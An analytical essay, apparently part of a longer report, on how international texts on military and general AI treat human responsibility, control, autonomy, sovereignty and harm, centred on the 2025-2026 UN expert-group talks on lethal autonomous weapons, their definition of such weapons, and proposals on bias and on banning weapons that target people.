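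The wording about machines was almost unchanged in the December 2025 draft, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed it in *Box V* (2026). No government seems to have argued the opposite, since the principle does not stop a state from building or using any weapon, and every government has an interest in preventing its enemies from blaming their software.

The 2019 principle was that human responsibility "must be retained", whereas in the December draft, states and individuals "remain at all times responsible and accountable" for their decisions about these weapons. A state could violate the older principle by using a weapon whose effects nobody could reasonably answer for. The newer sentence describes responsibility as persisting whatever a state does, so it is hard to see how anyone could violate it. Later paragraphs contained the practical duties, with "should" for clear interfaces, instructions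 and training, and "must" for internal investigations.

### Whether a declaration closes the responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias described the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We hold people responsible for what a machine does if they had enough control over it, including the ability to predict its behavior. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then harms someone, neither had enough control, so nobody is responsible. Matthias thought that society had to either give up such machines or accept that nobody would answer for some of the harm.

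Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers built it to make choices they could not foresee, and they may have warned the army about that risk. The commander sent it on a mission but did not order this attack. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow argued that a war can be fought justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

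This argument is weakest when applied to the commander. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that it is unpredictable has acted recklessly, and we can blame them as we would blame someone who fires into fog. But this doesn't cover a weapon that passed every test and then failed once in ten thousand missions. In 2016 Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compared such weapons to bridges. Regulators set a tolerable failure rate, and if a well-built bridge still collapses, there may be nobody to blame. War already includes deaths of this kind. In 2015 an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The military disciplined 16 personnel, but its investigators found no war crime because the crew had not known that they were attacking a hospital.

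The comparison with bridges is helpful, but the people who use a bridge usually live under the government that sets the standard. Civilians in an enemy country have no say in the failure rate of the weapons used there. This is a reason for an international standard, which the expert group's text does not contain.

A state is already responsible for what its armed forces do, whether they use rifles or machine-learning systems, so a declaration has no gap to close there. Individual criminal responsibility is harder to establish. Courts generally require proof of intent or knowledge. A commander can be guilty of failing to prevent subordinates' crimes, but that rule does not extend to machines, because a machine cannot commit a crime. A statement that individuals are responsible "for their decisions" does not resolve the difficult case, in which nobody decided on the outcome.

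Governments could assign the blame in advance, as the law in many countries does with dog owners. That might work for compensation, but using it as a basis for punishment risks scapegoating an officer who could not have foreseen the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failing system as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

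The best argument for the principle is that it changes what people do beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript, Belgium told the group in March 2026 that military commanders "will be held accountable if something goes wrong" and therefore demand weapons with predictable and controllable effects. An officer who expects to be held responsible for a weapon has a reason to refuse one that nobody understands. Accountability only has this effect if the officer knows how the weapon is likely to behave and investigators have records of what it did.

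Both were in the draft until September, under the names of predictability and traceability. Hankyoreh 21 reports the debate:

- Russia, India and Israel said that terms such as traceability and explainability were unclear.
- A representative of the University of Nottingham then supplied definitions. Traceability, for example, meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.
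- Türkiye objected that absolute predictability was unrealistic for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that it was not asking for absolute predictability.
- Italy called traceability and explainability important safeguards for responsible use.

States removed the terms anyway. They also removed the ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires, according to the same report. Israel had argued that the law requires only a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack. The United States considered the ban redundant. Austria could not understand the objections, since the paragraph had long been in the text without complaint and, in its view, fully reflected existing law. Türkiye still referred to the paragraph on the last afternoon, so if the magazine is right, states removed the ban that night.

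These were close to the conditions that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call tracing. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had warned in March that responsibility and accountability are meaningful only with meaningful human control. The adopted report keeps people responsible but drops several provisions that would have helped them foresee the harm or helped others reconstruct how it happened.

### Military AI outside the CCW

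Governments have made similar promises in texts that nobody can veto. The United States launched a political declaration on responsible military use of AI in February 2023 and published a revised version with its first supporters that November. The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits the same year.

| Text | On the human role | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| REAIM, The Hague (February 2023) | Human oversight of AI systems | About 60 states, including the United States and China |
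| American-led political declaration (November 2023) | Appropriate care by personnel, and a responsible human chain of command | Nearly 60 states by the end of 2024, without Russia or China |
| REAIM, Seoul (September 2024) | Human judgement and control over the use of force; no transfer of responsibility to machines | About 60 states, including the United States but not China |
| REAIM, A Coruña, Spain (February 2026) | Human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, and clear chains of command | 35 of the 85 states present, without the United States or China |

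The last three texts all mention responsibility or a chain of command, whichever governments led the drafting. The Seoul summit's text also included "human judgement and control", two years before the argument in Geneva over the order of those words. The United States accepted the phrase in Seoul, where the text was voluntary, covered military AI in general, and left each government to decide what to do.

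Support fell by almost half between Seoul and A Coruña. The wording is unlikely to explain the drop, because the Spanish text demanded no greater human role. In the meantime, the United States had changed its government and its attitude to international rules on AI. With both leading military powers absent, other states had less reason to sign.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

Some of the same governments accept "human control" without any qualifier when it applies to nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control of, and involvement in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use them. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should maintain control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the first time China had said so jointly with the United States.

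This promise requires the governments to give up very little, even though it looks like an exception to the American objection to "control". No president wants a machine to start a nuclear war, and a launch order is a single decision made at the top, whereas an ordinary war involves thousands of attacks. The Lima statement was also brief and included no definition, deadline or way for either side to check on the other.

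Even so, later texts have not consistently included the promise. The February 2023 version of the American political declaration contained a sentence worded almost identically to the 2022 commitment, but the November version omitted it. A similar sentence appeared in the 2024 Seoul plan, which China did not endorse. Two months later, Xi agreed to the narrower wording in Lima.

In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. Its disarmament committee had approved the draft in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia voted against it.

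The difference between the Lima statement and the resolution matters because a president may have only minutes to respond to a warning of an attack. If AI has filtered the satellite and radar data and recommended a response, the president still makes the decision, as the Lima statement requires, but may have no more chance to check the basis for the recommendation than the officer with 20 seconds.

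## Autonomy of persons, machines and states

An officer who has 20 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation has lost some autonomy in the ordinary sense, but in the UN weapons talks the word describes only the machine. Governments also defend their own kind of autonomy, which they usually call sovereignty. An agreement that protects one kind of autonomy may not protect the other two, and sometimes it weakens them.

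### What personal autonomy asks of AI

In the official commentary on its AI convention, the Council of Europe (2024) described individual autonomy as a capacity for self-determination, meaning that people can make choices without coercion and live freely. It added that people should have control over how AI is used in their lives and how it affects them.

AI can undermine a person's autonomy without forcing them to do anything. Suppose a gambling app finds that a customer bets more after arguments at home, and sends him a bonus offer whenever it detects one. The offer may be honest, but it manipulates him because it works by getting around his judgement. People also need certain facts to make choices. A patient who believes a nurse is answering her messages may tell a chatbot things she would not have told a company. The Council of Europe mentioned both dangers, imitation and manipulation,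 when it explained why its AI convention refers to autonomy.

Article 7 of the convention requires respect for individual autonomy as well as dignity, and the OECD's principles list the two together. Another article of the convention protects people's ability to form opinions freely. Under UNESCO's Recommendation, governments should ensure that users can tell whether they are dealing with a living being or an AI system imitating one, and can refuse to deal with the AI system. The most specific rule is in the EU's AI Act, a regional law, which since February 2025 has banned AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair people's ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

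Article 7 mentions neither manipulation nor informed choice. Both appear only in the commentary, which the Council of Europe does not treat as an authoritative interpretation. The Council of Europe's earlier *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023) included respect for individual autonomy in the treaty's stated purpose, whereas the first article of the final text names only human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This change probably matters little, since the duty to respect autonomy remains in Article 7. The legal article *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* argues that principles such as autonomy can also guide the development of human rights standards, so the term's meaning may become more specific over time.

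No weapons text protects personal autonomy. The convention excludes national defence from its scope (European Commission, 2025). In the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS, "autonomous" and "autonomously" describe only weapons and their functions.

The absence has an obvious reason. Soldiers do not consent to being attacked, and a rule requiring armies to respect their enemies' choices would rule out fighting altogether. But the law of war does require attackers to respect the decision to surrender. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender takes that choice away, so the drafters could have argued from autonomy, but they did not. The closest they came was a measure against automation bias, which would help operators form their own view of a target. The measure was meant to make attacks lawful, and the operator's freedom was at most a side effect.

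### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The expert group spent years deciding what a weapon must be able to do by itself to count as autonomous. It called the result a "characterization" because many states did not want to commit to a final definition. According to the United Nations transcript of 31 August 2026, Pakistan pointed out that this paragraph itself prohibits nothing and only sets the scope of the other provisions.

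Paragraph 25 of the adopted report, as EJIL: Talk! quotes it, begins with "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". These words cover a weapon whose sensors, computer and launcher are in different places, as Russia had insisted. The United States could not accept the earlier phrase "functionally integrated" and wanted the text to say that the functions themselves were integrated, so that the whole system, not just a component, identifies and attacks the target.

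Aurel Sari objects that "operating together" has no clear limit. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery operates together with it, even though the two are not functionally integrated, because the battery can fire without the data. In a large network, one radar may find the target today and another tomorrow, so nobody can say in advance which equipment belongs to the weapon.

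The next words are "that is capable of". On the last afternoon of the talks, In den Bosch stated for the record that what matters is what a system can do, not its purpose or primary function, according to the United Nations transcript. India had proposed "designed to" instead, but Ireland and Mexico objected that this would exclude too much. Their objection had merit, because a manufacturer could describe an armed drone as a reconnaissance aircraft with an extra feature.

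Sari fears that "capable" goes too far in the other direction. Read literally, the word could cover sensors and computers merely because they might contribute to an attack, and states that have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, might then have to review them as weapons. This reading seems too literal, because the sentence applies "capable" to the combination, and a radar on its own cannot attack anything. But we cannot judge what the combination is capable of without knowing what it includes, so his first objection makes the second harder to dismiss.

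The weapon must be capable of "identifying, selecting, and engaging a target". No participant has disputed that engaging a target means attacking it. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares the versions and shows that "identifying" and "selecting" caused much more trouble.

| Version | Functions | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 report | Identification, selection or engagement | One function might be enough |
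| August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | Software that only assists might count |
| November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Attack plus one other function |
| May 2025 | Select and engage | The chair treated identifying as part of selecting |
| December 2025 to September 2026 | Identify, select and engage | All three functions |

Requiring all three functions narrows the definition, but how much depends on what "identify" means. Sari found five meanings in the group's debates, from detecting an object to judging that it is a lawful target. In that last sense, hardly any existing weapon identifies targets. In the sense he considers dominant, a weapon identifies a target by matching sensor data to a stored profile. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles over an area, compares radar signals with a library of hostile ones, and dives at any match. Depending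 on the meaning, the definition covers either weapons that armies have owned for decades or mostly hypothetical ones, and the report does not state which meaning applies.

The attack must also take place "in a way that results in loss of life". Russia and the United States had demanded an element of lethality. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama asked on the afternoon of 31 August whether the text would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's limb but did not kill her. It would not, because the requirement excludes only weapons that cannot kill. Under subparagraph B, a weapon stays within the definition even when a particular use only injures people or destroys objects.

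The United States' own policy is broader. The Pentagon's directive covers any weapon that can select and engage targets without further operator intervention, and does not mention death. According to Air University's *So Just What Is a Killer Robot*, the most common definition of these weapons comes from the Pentagon's 2012 text. The difference is probably due to the group's mandate, which refers to "lethal" weapons and which Russia cited in support of the requirement. The wording is not settled within the Pentagon's framework either, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for an update.

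The last condition is that no human operator intervenes, which excludes the officer with the target list. Most of the group considers landmines excluded too, because they react to whatever touches them without selecting a target. Yet landmines are the worst case under the dignity argument. States have separate treaties on mines, but their exclusion from a text on autonomous weapons shows that the definition is based on the technology rather than the moral objection to it.

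### One drone, two orders

Subparagraph A defines who counts as having chosen the target. A weapon remains within the definition if people have set only "potential targets" or their characteristics, but not if the people responsible for the attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets".

Suppose an officer has a drone that can recognise tanks and attack them on its own. If she orders it to attack any tank in a forest of 100 square kilometres, the drone selects the targets, and the report's provisions on human judgement and control, limits on time and area, and bias all apply. If she orders the same drone, running the same software, to attack the five tanks that a scout has just seen beside a bridge, she has selected a specific group, so only the general law of war applies.

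The distinction is reasonable if the bridge is two minutes away. If the drone needs three hours to get there, the five tanks may have left and a captured tank with a surrendering crew may have arrived. Ireland warned the group that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system operates. A provision limiting duration would help most, but it does not apply because the officer chose the targets. On 31 August, In den Bosch tried to address the problem by adding a reference to the moment of engagement to his draft.

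Pakistan saw a bigger gap. Armies usually describe a group by its characteristics, so "all tanks in the forest" might count as a specific group, and the exclusion would then cover the weapons that had led states to start the talks. The ICRC proposed "group of specific targets" to prevent this, and Bangladesh supported the change because it would make clear that a human had chosen each target. In den Bosch kept his own word order, but on the last day he recorded an understanding that a category is not a specific group if the weapon itself selects targets within it. This helps, although the understanding is in the meeting record and not in the paragraph.

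The exclusion also fits badly with the capability test. The drone can choose its own targets, whatever the officer orders today. A lawyer reviewing it before purchase cannot know those orders and would presumably have to treat it as an autonomous weapon, while a lawyer advising on the attack at the bridge would not.

Stop Killer Robots (2025) had asked for a wide definition because prohibitions and duties can protect people only from weapons the text covers. However, a wide definition does not guarantee strict rules. The one adopted in 2026 does not distinguish weapons that attack people from weapons that attack objects, and states would have to add that distinction if they accepted the ban on anti-personnel systems urged in ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

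### China's five conditions

China proposed a much narrower test. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones and wanted to ban only the second class. An unacceptable weapon has five basic characteristics, all of which China had already listed in 2018:

- It carries enough force to kill.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
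- Nobody can terminate it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of the conditions or the target.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expected.

China presented these as features of a single class, so a weapon apparently needs all five to qualify. The third condition excludes any weapon with a working off switch from the class. Armies have good reasons to want an off switch, since a weapon that nobody can stop may hit its owner's forces. The fourth describes a weapon that is already unlawful, because the law of war prohibits indiscriminate attacks. A treaty on these terms would therefore ban weapons that hardly any government would want to build.

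The Harpy would not meet China's conditions for an unacceptable weapon, since it attacks only radars and does not learn. The drone in the forest would not meet them either. To be acceptable to China, a weapon must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. A drone that attacks only tanks but that nobody can recall therefore fits neither category.

China's list should be narrower than paragraph 25, because it describes what states should ban, while the paragraph describes everything the group wanted to discuss, most of which would remain legal. But China's 2018 paper used the same features to describe lethal autonomous weapons in general, not only those to be banned. Under that description, weapons with an off switch would have been exempt from the regulations as well as the ban, so China made a real concession when it joined the consensus on paragraph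 25.

### Sovereignty, fairness and access

In its simplest form, sovereignty is a state's right to make its own rules without interference. In debates about AI, many governments also claim a right to the technology itself, because a country that depends on foreign models and chips has little practical freedom to choose. It may be unable to enforce its rules on a company that can withdraw its service.

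China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 combined the two claims. It declared that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and that suppliers should respect the sovereignty and laws of the countries they sell to. It also opposed "exclusive groups" and technological monopolies, a fairly clear reference to American export controls on advanced chips.

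Indian governments have been wary of technology denial since the country's 1974 nuclear test, after which supplier countries formed a group to restrict nuclear exports. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said that governance also meant ensuring access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, talent, data and money are scarcest. Brazil's President Lula warned the UN General Assembly in 2024 of an "oligopoly of knowledge" in AI. The Group of 77, a coalition of more than 130 developing countries, had rejected technological monopolies in its 2023 Havana declaration.

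There is a good moral argument behind these statements. People in countries that build no advanced AI will still live with its effects on their jobs, elections and security. It seems unfair for them to share the risks but have little say in the rules and get few of the benefits. AI may also help most where doctors and teachers are scarce. But this argument is about people, and it supports their government's claim only to the extent that the government passes the benefits on to them.

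General Assembly resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity-building, supports the claim to access. China drafted it, more than 140 states co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 1 July 2024. It calls for states to help developing countries build their own capacity and for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. It applies only outside the military domain. On the scale used here, access is operative but voluntary.

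The United States supported the resolution but six months later issued a rule that would have capped exports of advanced AI chips to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May 2025, partly because it had offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Their complaints may have had some effect, but the resolution gave them no enforceable right. China also departed from its own principle in 2025, when it tightened export controls on rare earths, which chip manufacturers need.

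Like-minded governments refer to sovereignty more openly in their own texts. China's action plan of July 2025 listed respect for national sovereignty among its principles, and China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai. In the same month the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, declared in Rio de Janeiro that global AI governance should respect sovereignty, serve development and be accessible to all countries. The American official Michael Kratsios also appealed to the sovereignty of nations when he told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. He did not call for technology to be shared, which the United States has less reason to want.

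### When a state's freedom costs its citizens theirs

Sovereignty protects a government's choices, including the choice to restrict its citizens. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values". If a student in China asks a foreign company's chatbot what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, a truthful answer would probably break those rules. Under China's initiative, the company would have to follow local law, even though respecting the student's autonomy would mean telling the student what happened.

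Both approaches use the word "manipulation". The Council of Europe is concerned about AI that manipulates individuals, while China's initiative opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion and interfere in other countries' internal affairs or "social order". A foreign campaign of fake videos before an election would violate both principles, but accurate reporting that embarrasses a government could violate only China's. The European convention's commentary also lists the misuse of AI by states "for repressive purposes" among the risks.

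Defenders of sovereignty can answer that powerful states and companies also abuse their freedom, and that national law is often the only protection against them. In 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court suspended the social network X until it complied with the court's orders. Supporters saw a democracy enforcing its laws against a foreign billionaire, while critics saw censorship. Both sides could accept Brazil's right to decide and still disagree about the decision, so they needed another standard, such as freedom of expression, to settle it.

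Sovereignty can also block outside checks. When Türkiye joined the consensus in Geneva, it said that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. An army has good reason to keep these from its enemies, but secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to find out why a weapon killed the wrong people. Earlier that week, Ukraine had argued that the duty to suppress and investigate violations "does not lie exclusively within the internal jurisdiction of the state", according to a United Nations transcript.

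### Which meaning survives where

| Meaning | Weapons texts | Council of Europe convention | Voluntary texts on AI in general |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal autonomy | Absent | Operative and binding, in Article 7 | Operative but voluntary, at the OECD and UNESCO |
| Machine autonomy | Decides which weapons the text covers | Part of the definition of an AI system | Part of the OECD's definition |
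| State autonomy | Rarely named, but protected by the veto | Each party chooses its own measures | Named by China and BRICS; access in resolution 78/311 |

Machine autonomy appears in every kind of text because the term describes a technical property and imposes no moral requirement. The European convention uses "autonomy" first for a property of AI systems and, five articles later, for something those systems must not take from people.

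Personal autonomy survives only in texts that exclude war. The convention's duty is binding but vague, and the more specific language is in voluntary or regional texts.

State autonomy hardly needs its own clause in the CCW, where any government can block what it dislikes. It also shaped the wording. Türkiye refused language taken from Additional Protocol I, which it has not joined, and the December 2025 draft called for voluntary exchanges of practice on legal reviews, subject to national security. The claim to technology did worse. Under one of the 2019 guiding principles, the group's work should not hamper access to peaceful uses of autonomous technology, but the December draft had no such provision. A government can protect itself from interference by withholding consent, but it gets access only if other governments and companies give something up.

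## Harm: which kinds are named and whose count

Governments that disagree about dignity, control and sovereignty all say they want to spare civilians, so harm is the easiest of the five concepts to include in an agreement. But the harm these agreements cover is much narrower than what most people mean by the word.

### Harming people and wronging them

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg did the most to develop the idea of harm as a setback to someone's interests. To tell whether an event harmed a person, we usually ask whether they would have been better off without it.

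Wronging a person means violating a claim they have on us. Wronging someone often harms them too, but a stranger who slips into your house while you are away, sleeps in the spare bed and leaves no trace has wronged you without making you worse off. It is also possible to be harmed without being wronged, as when a baker loses customers to a better bakery. The law of war depends on this distinction. A soldier who kills an enemy soldier in combat does him about the greatest harm there is, but legally does him no wrong.

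### How the law of war turns harm into rules

| Rule | What attackers may not do | Whom it mainly protects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distinction | Aim at civilians or civilian objects | Civilians, except while they take a direct part in the fighting |
| Proportionality | Attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage | Civilians near a target |
| Precaution | Neglect feasible steps that would spare civilians | Civilians |
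| No superfluous injury | Use weapons that add to suffering without military need | Soldiers |
| No indiscriminate weapons | Use weapons that they cannot aim at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires | Civilians |

Separate rules prohibit attacks on soldiers who are surrendering, wounded or sick. They also prohibit denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors.

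The proportionality rule covers civilian deaths, injuries and damage to property. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) adds indirect effects that an attacker could reasonably foresee, however distant. These would include the deaths of patients because a strike cut off their hospital's power. Lawyers disagree about psychological injury, and ordinary fear generally does not count. Whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker expected, so an attack that kills many civilians can still be lawful.

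Autonomous weapons make that forecast harder, because the user does not choose each target. The ICRC concludes that the user must make sure in advance that every strike the weapon might carry out, across the whole area and period of its use, would be lawful. There is also a dispute about how to measure military advantage. Australia, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and several other states measure it over an attack as a whole. If a drone may strike 20 times, an army could try to justify civilian deaths in one strike by the benefits of all 20. The ICRC accepts this only where the strikes belong together, for example when they all target the radars of a single air-defence system.

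### A weapon that kills fewer civilians

In an invented example, an army wants to take a district with 100 enemy fighters and 1,000 civilians. It can send soldiers or release an autonomous weapon that attacks anyone whose sensor profile looks like an adult carrying a long object. A hundred of the civilians are farmers who carry spades and hoes.

| Outcome | Soldiers | Autonomous weapon |
| --- | --- | --- |
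| Civilians killed | 20 | 12 |
| Farmers among them | 2 | 10 |
| Fighters killed | 70 | 90 |
| Fighters who surrender and live | 20 | 0 |
| All deaths | 90 | 102 |

If only civilian deaths matter, the army should use the weapon, which saves eight lives. If every death matters equally, it should send the soldiers, because the weapon kills 20 fighters who would have surrendered. An instruction to reduce harm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose harm counts.

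Better software might change the totals. If the weapon recognised surrender perfectly, it would kill 82 people and the soldiers 90, so someone concerned only with harm would favour the machine on either count. But a farmer's risk of death would still rise from 2 per cent to 10 per cent, while everyone else's would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, and the farmers might fairly ask why their tools should put them in more danger to make their neighbours safer. The dignity objection would also remain, because it doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

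### The American argument

The United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a working paper for the expert group, makes the most detailed case that autonomy can protect civilians. It lists five ways:

- Weapons can destroy or disable themselves, like anti-aircraft shells that blow up before they fall back to the ground.
- Software can search hours of drone video and show commanders where civilians are.
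- Planners can estimate the effects of a strike in minutes, and choose a smaller bomb or a different angle.
- Automatic targeting can make weapons more accurate.
- Robots and automatic defences can face the enemy's fire first, so that soldiers have more time before they shoot back.

The paper's example on accuracy is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years until a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it. The United States concluded that states should encourage such innovation rather than try to "stigmatize or ban" it.

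These examples are good evidence for precision, but in most of them a person still chooses the target, as when someone chose the bridge and a laser guided the bomb to it. The exceptions include a munition that finds tanks with its own sensors and a gun that shoots down incoming mortar rounds, and both attack objects. The paper has no example of a weapon that selects people by itself. So it mostly defends weapons that the ICRC would allow with restrictions, and gives little support to those the ICRC wants to ban.

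The benefits also depend on testing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misidentifies its target less than once in 10,000 encounters, engineers need about 30,000 test encounters without an error. Even then, they learn little if the tests do not resemble the battlefield, where an enemy will try to hack and deceive the weapon. On 2 September 2026, according to the United Nations transcript, delegations argued over whether the report should ask for "realistic" simulations. In den Bosch had suggested dropping the word, but Ireland wanted to keep it because purely virtual tests would not be enough. Brazil could accept the change, but warned against any wording that might let states test these weapons in real operations.

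The United States accepts the need for tests. In a paper for CCW GGE (2019), it called internal review and testing essential to carrying out the law, and in 2026 it proposed wording on reliability tests. But a reliable weapon can still be dangerous. The weapon in the example would reliably shoot farmers, and a commander who did not know this could not plan around it, which is why other states also wanted predictability. Early in 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that frontier AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, as Varella reported. His statement deserves some weight, coming from a seller of frontier AI in a dispute with the Pentagon, although models have improved since and many autonomous weapons use much simpler software.

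Restraint in how often an army strikes matters too. If each strike kills half as many civilians but the army carries out three times as many strikes, civilian deaths rise by half. An army that risks no soldiers may well strike more often.

The duty of precaution can support either side of this debate. In the ICRC's view, it may require a commander to choose a different weapon if that would allow a person to step in and prevent civilian deaths. By the same logic, a commander might have to use an autonomous weapon if it actually endangered fewer civilians.

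### Soldiers, and the proposal to ban weapons that target people

The ICRC judges weapons by their effects on both civilians and combatants. The texts of the GGE on LAWS give combatants much less attention. The group's December 2025 draft banned weapons that cause superfluous injury, but it had no specific provision on combatants who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. They were covered only by the general requirement to obey the law of war.

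The ICRC doubts that a weapon working from a sensor profile could obey the law protecting people who are surrendering or wounded. There is no agreed sign of surrender. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. A soldier putting down his rifle may produce a similar sensor reading to one about to fire it. A wounded person may lie still, wave or crawl towards the enemy for help. If an army used many such weapons at once, they might kill everyone who tried to surrender, which could amount to denying quarter.

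Civilians pose a similar problem because a civilian who is legally protected and one who is not could produce the same sensor data. For example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base to sell them keeps that protection, but one who steals them for the enemy loses it during the theft.

In August 2026 the ICRC therefore asked the group to insert a new paragraph, 35 bis. It would prohibit "in all circumstances" the development and use of autonomous weapons designed or used to be "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It would also cover any weapon whose target profile "otherwise represents one or more persons". The words about presence, proximity and contact come from the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The addition about profiles is necessary because a drone can search for people by shape or heat, so they don't have to come close to trigger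 it.

The clause would not protect everyone. A weapon that attacks tanks also kills their crews, and the ICRC would allow it because a tank remains a lawful target for much longer than a person does. The ICRC points to earlier bans that made the same distinction, such as the landmine treaty. States also prohibited lasers designed to blind people but kept those that damage equipment. The ICRC also argues that a ban would have little effect on armies at present, since they mostly use autonomous weapons against objects.

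The legal case is strongest while machines are bad at reading human behaviour. If a future system recognised surrender more reliably than a frightened young soldier does, much of that case would weaken. The ICRC would then have to rely more on its ethical objection and on two other risks it raised in August, that armed groups might acquire or modify such weapons and that police might use them. Human rights law allows the police to use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, and a machine that fires at anyone who crosses a line would not usually meet that standard. But the CCW deals with armed conflict, so the group's text does not cover a demonstrator shot by a police robot.

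Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called for the same ban that month, and for one on unpredictable weapons, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). The ban never entered the draft, and its supporters had partly given up on it for now. The 42 countries that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025 included Kiribati and Malawi, which had both asked the UN for this ban a year earlier. In *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots welcomed the statement but noted that the ban was still missing. The ICRC's August paper similarly treated the ban as indispensable to a treaty but not as a condition for starting talks.

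### Bias, and the states that resist it

In statistics, bias is a systematic error. Colijn and Podar (2024), in *The issue of bias*, use the word for any flaw that makes an algorithm's estimate differ from the true value, including having too many or too few people from some group in the data. They object that the draft named only bias in data sets and automation bias. Reaching Critical Will's *Presentation on the legal and humanitarian implications of bias in military AI* adds that bias can come from a system's design and use. The farmers in the example are harmed by the system's design, because its profile would treat a spade as a sign of a fighter even if the data were perfect.

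The Khaleej Times opinion piece *UN discussions on killer robots must admit AI is often biased* warns that an AI system might classify civilian men as fighters because of assumptions about men's roles, or fail to recognise a woman of colour near a military site as human.

States have argued for years about algorithmic bias in weapons. In 2021 the chair's paper acknowledged that algorithms rely on data that "can perpetuate or amplify" social biases. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 9, No. 4* describes attempts to deny that this had implications for weapons. In 2023 the Philippines asked for a clearer reference to racial and gender bias. The InterAgency Institute's *Human control, bias and risk* (2025), which analysed transcripts of the 2024 talks, still listed bias among the deadlocks.

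The wording that got through was vaguer. The December 2025 draft asked states to prevent and mitigate "unintended bias" as much as possible, and named neither race nor gender. The word "unintended" limits this request significantly because it leaves out deliberate bias, such as an army programming a weapon to treat every man of fighting age as a fighter.

By September 2026 the United States was the main opponent of even this version. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the group that the two paragraphs on bias were "not related to IHL". It did not insist on deleting them, but wanted to remove the word "prevent" and limit them to bias that raises the risk of harm to civilians or of attacks on them. Other governments were more comfortable with the draft:

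- India supported both paragraphs and said they covered bias in algorithms, in data and in the way people interact with machines. Its 2024 reply to the UN had not raised the subject.
- Türkiye had no difficulty with them, but did not want them to discourage AI that keeps working when an enemy jams its communications.
- Chile read them as a duty to take care, without any guarantee of removing all bias.

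Under the American limit, the paragraphs would not cover a weapon that failed to recognise surrender by soldiers of one ethnic group, because its victims are not civilians. The farmers are civilians, but a state could reply that its weapon had lowered the risk to civilians as a whole. That reading would turn a rule about unfairness between groups into one about total casualties, which proportionality and precaution already cover.

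Stop Killer Robots drew the opposite conclusion at the same meeting, arguing that the answer to racism, sexism and ableism in these systems must include a ban on targeting people.

### Harm in general AI agreements

Outside the weapons talks, governments recognise many more kinds of harm. The Council of Europe's convention requires its parties to take measures so that AI use respects equality and the prohibition of discrimination. The OECD's principles, as revised in 2024, ask those who develop or use AI to address misinformation that it amplifies, while respecting freedom of expression. UNESCO's Recommendation asks governments to research and regulate possible harm to mental health, including depression, anxiety, social isolation and addiction.

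Of these three harms, discrimination has the strongest commitment and the most law behind it. Human rights treaties have defined it for decades, and the convention refers to its prohibition "as provided under applicable international and domestic law". Misinformation has no comparable definition, and a duty to suppress it could conflict with free speech. Harm to mental health from AI is newer still, which may be why UNESCO put research first.

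### Does existing law decide which harms survive?

These examples suggest that a kind of harm survives if existing law already defines it and disappears if not. The weapons talks only partly support this hypothesis.

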